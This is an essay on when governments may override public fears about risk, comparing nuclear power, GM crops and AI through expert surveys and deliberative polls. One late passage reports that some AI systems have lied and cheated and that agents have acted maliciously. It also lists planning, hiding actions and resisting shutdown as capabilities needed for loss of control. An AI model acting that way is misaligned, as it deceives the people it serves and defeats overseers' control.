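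In principle, this combines people's own values with the correct facts. But someone who accepts a danger for higher pay may refuse the same danger when a neighbour's waste dump imposes it without their consent. Surveys that ask people what they would pay also have problems. Some respondents object to putting a price on safety and answer with zero or an absurd sum. Analysts usually discard these answers, even though the objection expresses a value. Other answers contain the errors that the analysis should remove, such as the neglect of probability in the arsenic experiments.

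### Fears that express values

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) made a more basic objection in *Fear of Democracy*, their review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*. They argued that he had ignored cultural cognition, the tendency of people to form beliefs about risk that fit their idea of a good society. They place people's worldviews on two scales, from hierarchy to equality and from individualism to communitarianism. Hierarchical individualists tend to think industry is safe, because regulating it would imply that business leaders are incompetent and that markets don't work. Egalitarians tend to think industry is dangerous, because they already blame it for inequality.

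If this is right, a belief about danger that looks like a mistake may also express a value, and officials who correct the belief will override the value. Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, gives nuclear waste as an example. Nuclear power troubles some people partly because of what leaving permanently toxic waste to later generations would imply about their society. An estimate of the chance that those generations will find a solution doesn't address this concern. Similarly, some people oppose a ban on handguns because they think it is servile to depend entirely on the state for protection, and a study showing that a ban would save lives would not address that objection.

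These examples are weaker than they look, because neither involves a factual error. Sunstein's rule already requires officials to respect a moral objection to leaving waste behind. The harder case for him is someone whose dislike of the companies that run a reactor leads them to believe, wrongly, that it is about to explode. Kahan and colleagues would say this belief expresses a value too. But officials can respect the dislike, for example by putting the reactor under public ownership, without planning for an explosion.

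The objection has more force against the experts. In a blog post, *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, Kahan (2005) grants that scientists may know more than the public about the size of a risk, but says they also disagree with one another along cultural lines and have no special competence to decide what kind of society the law should promote. The toxicologists in industry, universities and government who disagreed about chemicals may be an example of such cultural disagreement. An agency could believe it was correcting the public's factual errors when it was partly replacing the public's values with its own.

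People also disagree about what the experts think. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2010 study of 1,500 US adults in which 78% of egalitarian communitarians thought most expert scientists agreed that global warming was happening. Among hierarchical individualists, 81% thought scientists were divided or mostly disagreed that it was happening. Both groups may have been willing to follow the experts, so a government that simply announced the experts' conclusions might persuade only people who already agreed.

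Kahan doesn't think governments should respond to every fear that expresses a value, because some of the values are unjust. For example, if patients want to know whether their surgeon has HIV but calmly accept much larger risks from the operation itself, their fear may have more to do with disapproval of the people they associate with AIDS. He also suggests a defence of Sunstein that Sunstein didn't offer. When officials talk only about costs and benefits, they avoid declaring that one side's way of life has won, and people with opposing values may find the decision easier to accept. Kahan is unsure whether this is a good enough reason to leave decisions to experts. It differs from Sunstein's reason because it would still apply if the experts' estimates were no better than anyone else's.

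### Whether careful thought corrects the error

Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, not an alternative to it. Most people have no time to study reactors, so they adopt the views of people they trust. Like any other mental shortcut, this can lead to false beliefs.

Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that Sunstein had conflated two questions. The first was whether bounded rationality explains cultural cognition, and they said no. The second was whether the law should follow beliefs that people form in this way, and they said "sometimes". They also conceded that democracy doesn't require respect for every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken, and that they had overstated their position if they had seemed to say it does. After this concession, the two sides were closer than the titles of their articles suggest.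 Both thought that officials could disregard some false beliefs, but they disagreed about how many.

Kahan and his colleagues spent the next ten years testing whether people disagree about risks because they rely on mental shortcuts. If so, those who reason most carefully should be closest to the experts and to one another. But on climate change, fracking and the carrying of concealed handguns, the people who scored highest on tests of careful reasoning were the most polarised.

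One of their experiments suggests why. They showed people a table of made-up results from a skin cream trial and asked whether the cream had worked. Fewer than half got the answer right, and people who were better with numbers did better, whatever their politics. Other participants saw a table with the same layout, labelled as results from a study of gun control and crime. In this group, skill with numbers helped a great deal when the right answer suited a person's politics, but little or not at all when it didn't. The most numerate participants seem to have used their skill mainly to find the answer they wanted.

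This is good evidence against Sunstein's explanation, but weaker evidence against his rule. Someone who misreads a table because of their politics has still misread it, however clever they are. But the rule also assumes that people would disown their errors if they thought about them carefully, so that officials who ignore the errors are giving people what they would want on reflection. On the most divisive risks, more reflection may only make people surer of what they already believed. That would make it harder for officials to say they were acting on the public's behalf, even if they could still say the public was wrong.

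Most risks don't divide people this way. In the United States, people who know more science are more likely to agree with scientists about GM food, radiation from mobile phones and artificial sweeteners, whatever their worldview. A 2015 Pew survey found that 37% of US adults thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Sunstein's account fits that gap well, but it fits nuclear power less well because opinion on reactors follows worldview. Fear of AI may be starting to follow worldview too, since concern about extinction has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. If so, specialists who explain the danger more clearly may persuade only one side.

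### A typical year and a very bad year

It isn't always clear which of the public's beliefs is supposed to be mistaken. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who studied fear of nuclear power with Slovic, gives an example in Scientific American's *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough*. The researchers found that some people strongly opposed nuclear power even though they believed it killed very few people a year. When asked what they meant by risk, these opponents were thinking about the potential for a catastrophe. Technical experts agreed with lay people that deaths in a typical year were low, but they saw less potential for disaster, while the public emphasised what could happen in a very bad year.

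A campaign that told these people how few deaths nuclear power had caused would therefore have told them something they already believed. To show that they were wrong, officials would have needed evidence about the bad year. Even then, people could have been disagreeing about how many would die, about how likely such a year was, or about how much it should count. The first two are questions of fact and the last is a question of values. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, and another kills nobody for 99 years and then 10,000 people in a single accident:

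- Steady technology: 100 deaths a year
- Catastrophic technology: 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 deaths a year on average

Someone who prefers the steady technology hasn't made an arithmetic mistake. Ten thousand deaths at once could empty a city and overwhelm its hospitals, and people may reasonably care about that as well as the number of deaths. But if that person believed the accident would kill 100,000, they would be overestimating the average tenfold, and under Sunstein's rule officials could correct for that part of their fear. Many lay people in the 1976 research expected a toll that high. They were probably wrong, but the official estimate at the time was also incomplete.

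Nearly all of the disagreement about AI concerns the very bad year. The specialists, other AI experts and the public can all see that AI has not taken control of the world yet. A specialist who judges reactors by a typical year and AI by its worst year is using "risk" in two senses, and should compare the worst cases of both.

The rule gives officials little guidance on AI. Experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI run from 5% or less to near certainty, so officials have no agreed figure to use in correcting the public. A voter who says 3% or 30% agrees with some experts and disagrees with others. Officials could perhaps treat it as an error to think that a catastrophe is impossible, or certain to happen next year, but not to hold a view that many informed people share.

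Vague words make errors even harder to identify. Fischhoff mentions a US intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". The analysts who signed it had meant anything from 20% to 80%. If professionals can differ this much about a phrase they agreed on, a poll in which voters call extinction "likely" or "unlikely" can't show that they have the probability wrong.

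Specialists have better evidence for a different complaint, that voters who expect a catastrophe still give AI a low priority. The low priority might reflect an error or a value. One voter may care more about people who are ill now than about a disaster that might never come. Another may not have noticed that the two beliefs are hard to reconcile. Sunstein's rule would protect only the first voter's ranking, but both voters would give the same answer in a poll.

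### Asking people again after they have learned more

If officials want to know what people would think with better information, they can give some people the information and ask them. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a method for this, the deliberative poll, at Stanford in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes how organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. Participants tend to learn a lot, and their average opinion often moves substantially. Those who began far apart can end up closer together on complicated policies, as opposed to symbolic issues tied to people's identities.

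A change of opinion does not prove that people were mistaken before. In a passage that Kahan quotes, Sunstein himself writes that discussions of small risks tend to increase concern "even if those discussions consist largely of reassurance", and that officials might do best to change the subject. If he is right, discussing any unlikely disaster will leave people more worried, whether or not the danger is real.

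Kahan expects feelings to influence people's opinions about risk more once they have information. He and his colleagues asked people about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials and devices. About 80% had heard little or nothing about it, yet close to 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings and worldviews explained more of the differences in opinion among people who received information first than among those who didn't. Kahan says the study is not conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that informed people will come to agree.

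#### South Korea's reactors

South Korea held the most careful of these exercises in 2017. President Moon Jae-in announced in June that citizens would debate whether to finish two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, and construction stopped during the debate. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), a committee telephoned about 20,000 people and then chose 500 at random, taking account of demographics. Participedia, a database of public participation projects, reports that 478 came to an orientation day in September. The committee then posted them a 70-page book. The committee wrote two chapters, on the process and on nuclear power, and the opposing sides wrote the other two. The citizens heard lectures from competing experts, questioned them, and met for a final three days in October.

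Of the 471 people who completed the process, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to abandon them. Jung (2017) reports in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* that the gap was much larger than the 3.5-percentage-point margin of error. Kim Ji-hyung, who led the committee, said that members had become increasingly convinced and that many in their twenties and thirties had changed their views. The government then resumed construction.

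This looks like a victory for the view that people fear reactors because they are badly informed. But the committee's first survey had found 36.6% in favour of finishing the reactors, 27.6% against and 35.8% undecided. Support for abandoning the reactors therefore grew too:

- For finishing: 59.5 − 36.6 = 22.9 points gained
- For abandoning: 40.5 − 27.6 = 12.9 points gained

The totals don't show whether any opponents changed sides, because undecided people could account for the whole change. Deliberation clearly helped people make up their minds, and more of them decided in favour of the reactors. It's less clear that it corrected anyone's mistaken fear, since some may have been persuaded by arguments about cost or electricity supply without changing their view of the danger.

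The choice was also unusual because the reactors were already about 30% complete and $1.4 billion had reportedly gone into them, according to Power Magazine. People who would have opposed a new plant might have voted to finish these. Of the panel's members, 53.2% favoured reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep it the same and only 9.7% wanted more. Since only 40.5% had voted to abandon the reactors, at least one member in eight must have wanted both to finish them and to use less nuclear power overall. A government that cited the panel as proof that informed citizens want more reactors would be ignoring the majority who wanted to rely less on nuclear power.

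The timing of the last survey may also have affected the answers. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, studied the members' written answers about what the government should do next. The course materials had hardly mentioned local people and companies, yet concerns about them came up 189 times, behind only nuclear power and renewable energy. Kim and Yim traced this to a speech just before the survey, in which a campaigner against the reactors described residents demanding to be moved away. They concluded that the panel had given too much weight to the last thing it heard. If the speech also influenced the vote, it probably reduced the majority for finishing the reactors.

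#### Britain's debate on GM crops

Britain's experience with GM crops was very different. In the summer of 2003 the government paid for a national debate called GM Nation? that included more than 600 local meetings. About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and more than half of them never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. But anyone could take part, so people who already felt strongly were much more likely to. Their answers are weak evidence of what the public thought, and even weaker evidence of what it would have thought with more information.

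The organisers had expected this problem, so they also recruited 77 people who had shown no particular interest in the subject. The recruits met in small groups, spent two weeks looking into GM crops, and met again. Learning more had made them warier on the whole. They were more willing to believe that genetic modification could help medicine and poor countries, but more doubtful that it would make food cheaper or benefit the environment, and more convinced that nobody knew enough about its long-term effects on health.

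A defender of GM crops can fairly reply that 77 people are too few to represent a country, and that they did much of their reading on their own, so some of what they learned may have been false. But the result should not be dismissed only because it was unfavourable to GM crops. Farmers had been growing them on a large scale for less than ten years, so nobody had observed their effects over a lifetime. The participants may have had their facts roughly right and wanted more certainty than the experts did before eating something new. Under Sunstein's rule, officials should respect that preference, at least where shoppers can't easily choose for themselves. The preference would not justify stopping farmers from planting Golden Rice in poorer countries, where a shortage of vitamin A makes delay far more harmful.

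#### A talk on extinction at Harvard

The evidence on AI is much thinner. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the book he had written with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and took audience questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 of the about 180 people there answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third gave a higher answer than before, 7% gave a lower one, and the rest did not change.

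Newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

This may be weak evidence that people fear AI too little because they haven't heard the arguments, though specialists might take it that way. Before the talk, people who had heard little about the subject did not give noticeably lower estimates than the rest. The differences appeared only afterward. The talk had the least effect on those who knew the arguments best, and the only two self-described experts who changed their answers lowered them, though two people are too few to show a trend. If newcomers had been correcting an error, we would expect them to end up closer to the people who knew the subject well, but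 they seem to have moved past them.

The audience wasn't typical of the public either. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some may have raised their answers afterward because the speaker they had just heard plainly hoped they would. Kestin's objections gave the evening some balance, but no opponent had equal time, whereas both sides did in Korea. Soares was also one of the study's two authors.

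Given his remark about low-probability risks, Sunstein would expect an hour of talk about extinction to raise people's estimates of it even if the arguments were bad. This effect is not inevitable, since the Korean panel discussed reactors for a month and ended up more willing to finish them. But Korea's organisers gave both sides equal room. Without a similar exercise on AI, we can't tell how much of the shift at Harvard came from strong arguments and how much from hearing mainly one side.

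The audience's shift would count as learning if judged against the specialists, but as a growing error if judged against AI researchers in general. The audience's estimates were already far above those of AI researchers, and the talk widened the gap. But the talk did move the audience towards the view of Soares, who expects extinction if companies carry on as they are.

### What the rule allows in each direction

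Sunstein's rule justifies some overrides in both directions. Householders who ignore radon because they don't know it causes lung cancer are making a factual mistake, and most presumably want to avoid the cancer. The EPA can warn them, and spend money on radon that they would rather it spent on waste dumps. If the laureates are right, people who oppose Golden Rice only because they believe it will poison them are also mistaken, and a government can approve the rice despite their fear.

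The rule gives less support to broader claims about both technologies. Some opponents of nuclear power have false beliefs about accidents, but others object to leaving waste to their descendants. Some opponents of GM crops, like Prince Charles, have religious reasons. Governments don't have to give in to every such objection; one person's religious belief, for example, is a poor reason to stop another from growing food. But governments do have to answer these objections as disagreements about values, which they can't do by publishing a better estimate of the risk.

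For AI, officials could use the rule to correct clear mistakes, such as the belief that no serious researcher worries about extinction. They couldn't use it to impose the specialists' probability on everyone else, because other informed people reject it. They also couldn't use it to overrule people who accept that the danger is real but still don't want to give up AI's benefits. Some specialists would say that nobody who understood the danger could make that choice, but that is a prediction about what better-informed people would decide, and it might be wrong.

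Officials who act on predictions of this kind can easily deceive themselves into assuming that anyone who knew the facts would agree with them. A government that claims to know what its citizens would want can also claim their support for almost anything. If it bans a technology against the wishes of most voters, or builds a reactor beside a town that has refused it, it should have good evidence that the people it is overruling would come to agree.

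A panel like Korea's is one way to get that evidence. It took three months, and World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* puts the cost of pausing construction at about $88 million, which is small compared with the $1.4 billion already spent. A government considering a ban on developing more powerful AI could have 500 randomly chosen citizens spend a month hearing from specialists, sceptical AI researchers and companies, then ask them whether development should continue. If most of them still wanted it to, officials could no longer say they were only correcting an error, and would have to justify the ban another way.

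## When expert judgement earns deference

Another way to justify overruling people is to show that experts know better than they do. A patient with no medical training can sensibly take a surgeon's advice, and a government can follow its radiation scientists for much the same reason. Officials who rely on this principle must show that the experts deserve trust on the question at hand, but they don't have to predict what voters would think after studying it. The principle can justify either more or less caution than the public wants, because experts can earn trust by warning people as well as by reassuring them.

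### Four conditions for trusting experts

Most people can't check a scientific argument themselves, but they can check whether the person making it is trustworthy. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) lists things that anyone with a high-school education and web access can find out about an expert. They include whether the expert publishes research in the field and is respected by others who do, whether anyone with a stake in the answer has paid the expert, and whether the expert replies to critics or just repeats a claim after critics have refuted it. People can also find out whether trustworthy experts agree from literature reviews, surveys of specialists and reports by scientific academies.

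Anderson's main example is climate change. One review found that 75% of the papers it covered endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming or took it for granted. The other 25% dealt with methods or the distant past, and none rejected that view. When experts agree this widely, Anderson thinks lay people should accept their view even if a few scientists dissent. Until experts reach such agreement, she says, lay people should "suspend judgment".

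Anderson asked what citizens should believe, but her answer also bears on when a government may overrule them. If citizens could check that a group of experts is trustworthy, officials who follow that group are not asking them to trust experts blindly.

But credentials don't guarantee accuracy. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), notes that people can check some predictions, such as the date of an eclipse, without understanding how the expert made them. He also warns against judging a view only by how many experts hold it, because a hundred experts who all take their opinion from one leader are hardly better evidence than the leader alone.

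The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuitions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that experts develop reliable intuitions only if their field has regular patterns and they have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Fischhoff wrote in Scientific American that weather forecasters are accurate because they can compare each forecast with a rain gauge. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. With new technologies such as gene editing, he expects feedback to take a long time, and until it comes the experts won't know how accurate their estimates are.

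These arguments suggest four conditions:

- **Competence:** the experts have studied the question that the policy depends on, not just a neighbouring one.
- **Agreement:** most of them give similar answers, and they did not all get the answer from the same place.
- **Feedback:** they have made similar judgements before and found out whether they were right.
- **Freedom from interest:** their income and reputation don't depend on the answer, or experts with opposing interests give the same one.

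No group of experts meets all four perfectly, but a mild override can rest on weaker credentials than a strong one.

### The record on reactors

Reactor experts have had plenty of feedback on normal operation and very little on disasters. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 tried to calculate the risk of disasters instead. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, commissioned the study from a team led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. The team estimated how often valves, pumps and operators would fail, and combined these estimates into a probability for each kind of accident. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in them.

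The study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so we can compare this estimate with what happened:

- Expected meltdowns: 20,000 × 1/20,000 = 1
- Actual meltdowns: 5 (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima)

The comparison is unfair to the study in some ways. Rasmussen's team analysed two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. One earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are arguably a single accident. Even if the study's rate were correct, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. The record therefore doesn't prove that the experts were too optimistic, though it gives no sign that they were too cautious.

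Experts seem to have been closer than the public on how many people a nuclear accident would kill, though how much closer is uncertain. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within a few months. Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths run from about 4,000 to tens of thousands, and depend heavily on the linear no-threshold model. The lower estimates suggest that lay people who expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year were too pessimistic, but the higher ones suggest that many were not.

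The experts' case is much stronger for reactors that are working normally. Operators have measured radiation releases for decades, and the doses to people nearby are very small. Many nuclear experts work for the industry, but the international radiation bodies have kept a model that the industry dislikes, and even that model implies little harm from such doses. People can therefore believe that the harm is small without trusting the industry.

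### The record on chemicals and GM crops

Toxicologists have a harder job because a cancer may appear decades after someone breathed or swallowed a chemical, and doctors usually can't tell what caused it. For many chemicals the main evidence comes from animal tests, and the toxicologists in the 1992 survey disagreed about the value of those tests. Their views on chemicals also differed by employer. As a group, they therefore fall short on agreement, feedback and freedom from interest.

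Deferring to experts can go badly wrong, as it did with leaded petrol. From the 1920s Robert Kehoe assured Americans that the amounts of lead they normally encountered were harmless. He was the country's leading authority on the subject for about forty years, and his laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the lead additive. Later researchers found that such amounts could damage children's brains, and the United States finished removing lead from petrol for cars in 1996. Anyone who deferred to Kehoe would have been wrong, but could have found a reason to doubt him by asking who paid for his research.

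This is a reason not to trust "the experts on chemicals" as a group. A government can still follow experts on a particular chemical if they have studied it for a long time and researchers with different employers agree.

GM food comes closer to meeting the conditions. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies compared health trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no sign that GM food had caused more disease. The comparison could miss a small effect, or one that takes fifty years to appear, but it would probably reveal a large one. This is better evidence than Pew's survey, in which 88% of American scientists said GM food was safe. Many of those scientists work in unrelated fields, and Anderson gives little weight to scientists outside the field in question.

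Seed companies profit from the conclusion that GM crops are in themselves no riskier than conventional ones. But research funded by the European Union reached the same conclusion, even though many European governments had restricted the crops. Experts in food safety have no special authority on whether a few companies should control the supply of seed.

### What experts estimate about AI

Researchers have asked several groups of experts how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the answers differ widely. The estimates below are all medians.

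| Who and when | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Expert panel, May to June 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |
| The same panel, if AI progress is slow | The same event | 2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
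| Specialists in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament, 2022 | The same event | 2.13% |

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. The tournament brought together 80 of them and 89 experts, and Hadshar described it in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament and the 2023 survey are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has changed so much since.

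The figure for safety leaders comes from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), which reports answers from before a conference on existential risk. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and some respondents had different outcomes in mind. One put extinction itself below 10% and thought humans could permanently lose power without the future necessarily being bad.

The newest source is the expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert's risk estimate for 2100 was five times as high if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. Rapid progress meant that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, while slow progress meant that it was still only a capable assistant. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from different expectations of how fast AI will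 progress. But even experts who agreed that progress would be fast disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of the world's population.

The panel agreed far more about smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. These estimates are better evidence that the public fears AI too little than any of the extinction estimates, because experts and superforecasters, who often disagree about AI, both gave much higher answers than the public.

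In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about a middle level of harm. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. Between September and November 2025, 214 experts completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

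On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking or designing weapons. The experts thought practical, cost-effective precautions would reduce this to 12%.

These numbers are alarming, but "catastrophe" means much less than extinction. A million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses would count. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, so five years at that rate would pass the financial threshold, although AI plays a part in only some of those crimes. The averages also don't show what Saeri and colleagues call sharp divergence over how likely the worst outcomes were. Experts disagreed most about risks with no precedent, including AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

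### Whether forecasting records settle the dispute

If either specialists or superforecasters had a much better record of predicting AI, we could give that group's forecasts more weight. So far, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change.

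Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that AI went on to make on four tests, while specialists had given it 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

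This counts slightly in the specialists' favour. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so they amount to little more than one test. Someone can also be right that AI will become powerful but wrong that it will kill people. Across the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

Specialists can also point to their prediction that advanced AI systems would deceive people and resist control. They made it before there was much evidence, and some systems have since lied and cheated. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. But the article also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning,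 hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Specialists have therefore been able to check their predictions about misbehaviour against some evidence, but they have had no feedback on whether it leads to catastrophe.

### Whether the sceptics have studied the danger

AI-risk specialists often say that most AI researchers have never looked into the danger, so their opinions should count for less. Field's survey offers some support for this. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight (the study of how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves), 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it.

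But unfamiliarity explains only a little of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so each side tended to know less about what the other studied. Of all respondents, 77% agreed technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many researchers seem to take the danger seriously without accepting the specialists' estimate of it.

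If sceptics of AI risk were merely uninformed, those who studied the arguments should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the best test of this so far, a small project with 22 participants who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They worked through the arguments together, and neither group moved much. The sceptics had therefore heard the case for concern when they rejected it, although they may have been stubborn.

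The 2023 survey of AI researchers points the same way. According to the *FAQ* by AI Impacts, which ran the survey, researchers who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. People who have barely considered a question may not give a reliable answer to it, but the result counts equally against the view that only ignorance keeps researchers calm and the view that worried researchers produced the 5% by answering the survey in greater numbers.

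### Whether the specialists chose the field because they were worried

Critics reply that specialists know the arguments because they were already worried. Homeopaths have read more about homeopathy than most doctors have, but this doesn't make them better judges of whether it works.

The same objection applies to nuclear engineers. Someone who thought reactors were a menace would be unlikely to become one, so nuclear engineers are probably more confident about reactors than equally intelligent people who chose another career. But they see how real reactors perform, and an engineer who says a type of valve never fails will eventually learn whether that is true. AI-risk specialists may be no more biased than nuclear engineers, but they get much less feedback that would correct the bias.

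Specialists' opinions may also be less independent of one another than their number suggests. A reader of the safety leaders' survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, given them memos by prominent members of the group to read, and then asked what they thought. One of those involved replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Even so, the group's median of 25% is weak evidence of what a neutral group of equally knowledgeable people would conclude.

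Larger surveys have a milder version of this problem, because most people ignore the invitation. O'Donovan and colleagues received usable answers from about 4% of the researchers they wrote to. The response rate was about 10% for Field and about 15% for the 2023 survey. Saeri and colleagues report that about 20% of the experts whose invitations they could track took part, and they acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

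Some researchers stay away for the opposite reason. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to answer them, because he thought their framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that people like him could be about 10% of those who didn't respond. We can work out how much difference they would make. About 20,000 researchers received an invitation and 2,778 answered:

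- People who refused because of their opinions: 17,222 × 0.10 ≈ 1,722
- Everyone else: 20,000 − 1,722 = 18,278
- Share of all 20,000 who would say 5% or more: (18,278 × 0.50) ÷ 20,000 ≈ 46%

If everyone who refused would have answered below 5%, and the others who didn't respond resemble those who did, the median would fall only slightly below 5%. Selection is a serious problem for surveys of specialists, but it probably doesn't explain why so many ordinary AI researchers say there is some chance of catastrophe.

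### Who gains from warning and who gains from reassurance

AI companies both warn about their products and sell them, so it's hard to say whether they gain more by exaggerating the risks or by playing them down. Warnings can serve as advertising, and Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that talk of doomsday also fuels competition between nations and weakens the case for regulation. But company heads who called for a slowdown in 2026 were asking for something that could cost them money, though it could also protect the leading companies from their rivals.

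The cynic may be right, but the same explanation covers both warnings and reassurances, so we can't use it to tell which is true. Company statements therefore deserve little weight in either direction. Individual employees who resign in protest are more credible because they give up pay and influence, but their resignation shows only that they are sincere.

Campaigners have interests too. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that over half of the people surveyed thought the risk of losing control of AI was at or above the level they found acceptable. The institute acknowledges in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) that it ran the project with support from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.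 This support doesn't mean the answers are false, but we should want to know about it, just as we would want to know if a seed company had paid for a survey on GM food.

Money doesn't seem to explain why most AI experts are less worried than specialists. In Field's survey, academics were almost as likely as people in industry to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Many academics hope for industry grants or jobs, so they are not entirely independent, but they have less to lose than someone whose salary depends on selling AI.

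### What disagreement among experts implies

If experts can't agree about AI, officials can't claim to be following them when they overrule the public. The disagreement isn't evidence that the public is right, but in a democracy it leaves the decision with voters and the people they elect, who would have a right to make it even if they knew no more than anyone else.

Some specialists draw a different conclusion, that the disagreement is itself alarming. Suppose we can't tell which side of the adversarial collaboration is right, and so give both equal weight:

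- Average of the two estimates: (20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2 ≈ 10%

To bring the average down to 1%, we would have to give the concerned group a weight of less than 5%, which means being more than 95% sure that the sceptics were right. Few people could justify that much confidence from what we know about the two groups. Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

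However, the result depends on how we combine the estimates. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, gives about 1.5%. High estimates also have a disproportionate effect on a simple average. Someone who was certain that a new food additive would kill everyone could push the average to 1%, even if we gave their opinion a weight of just 1%. So we first have to decide how much weight each group deserves, and the evidence on AI doesn't settle that.

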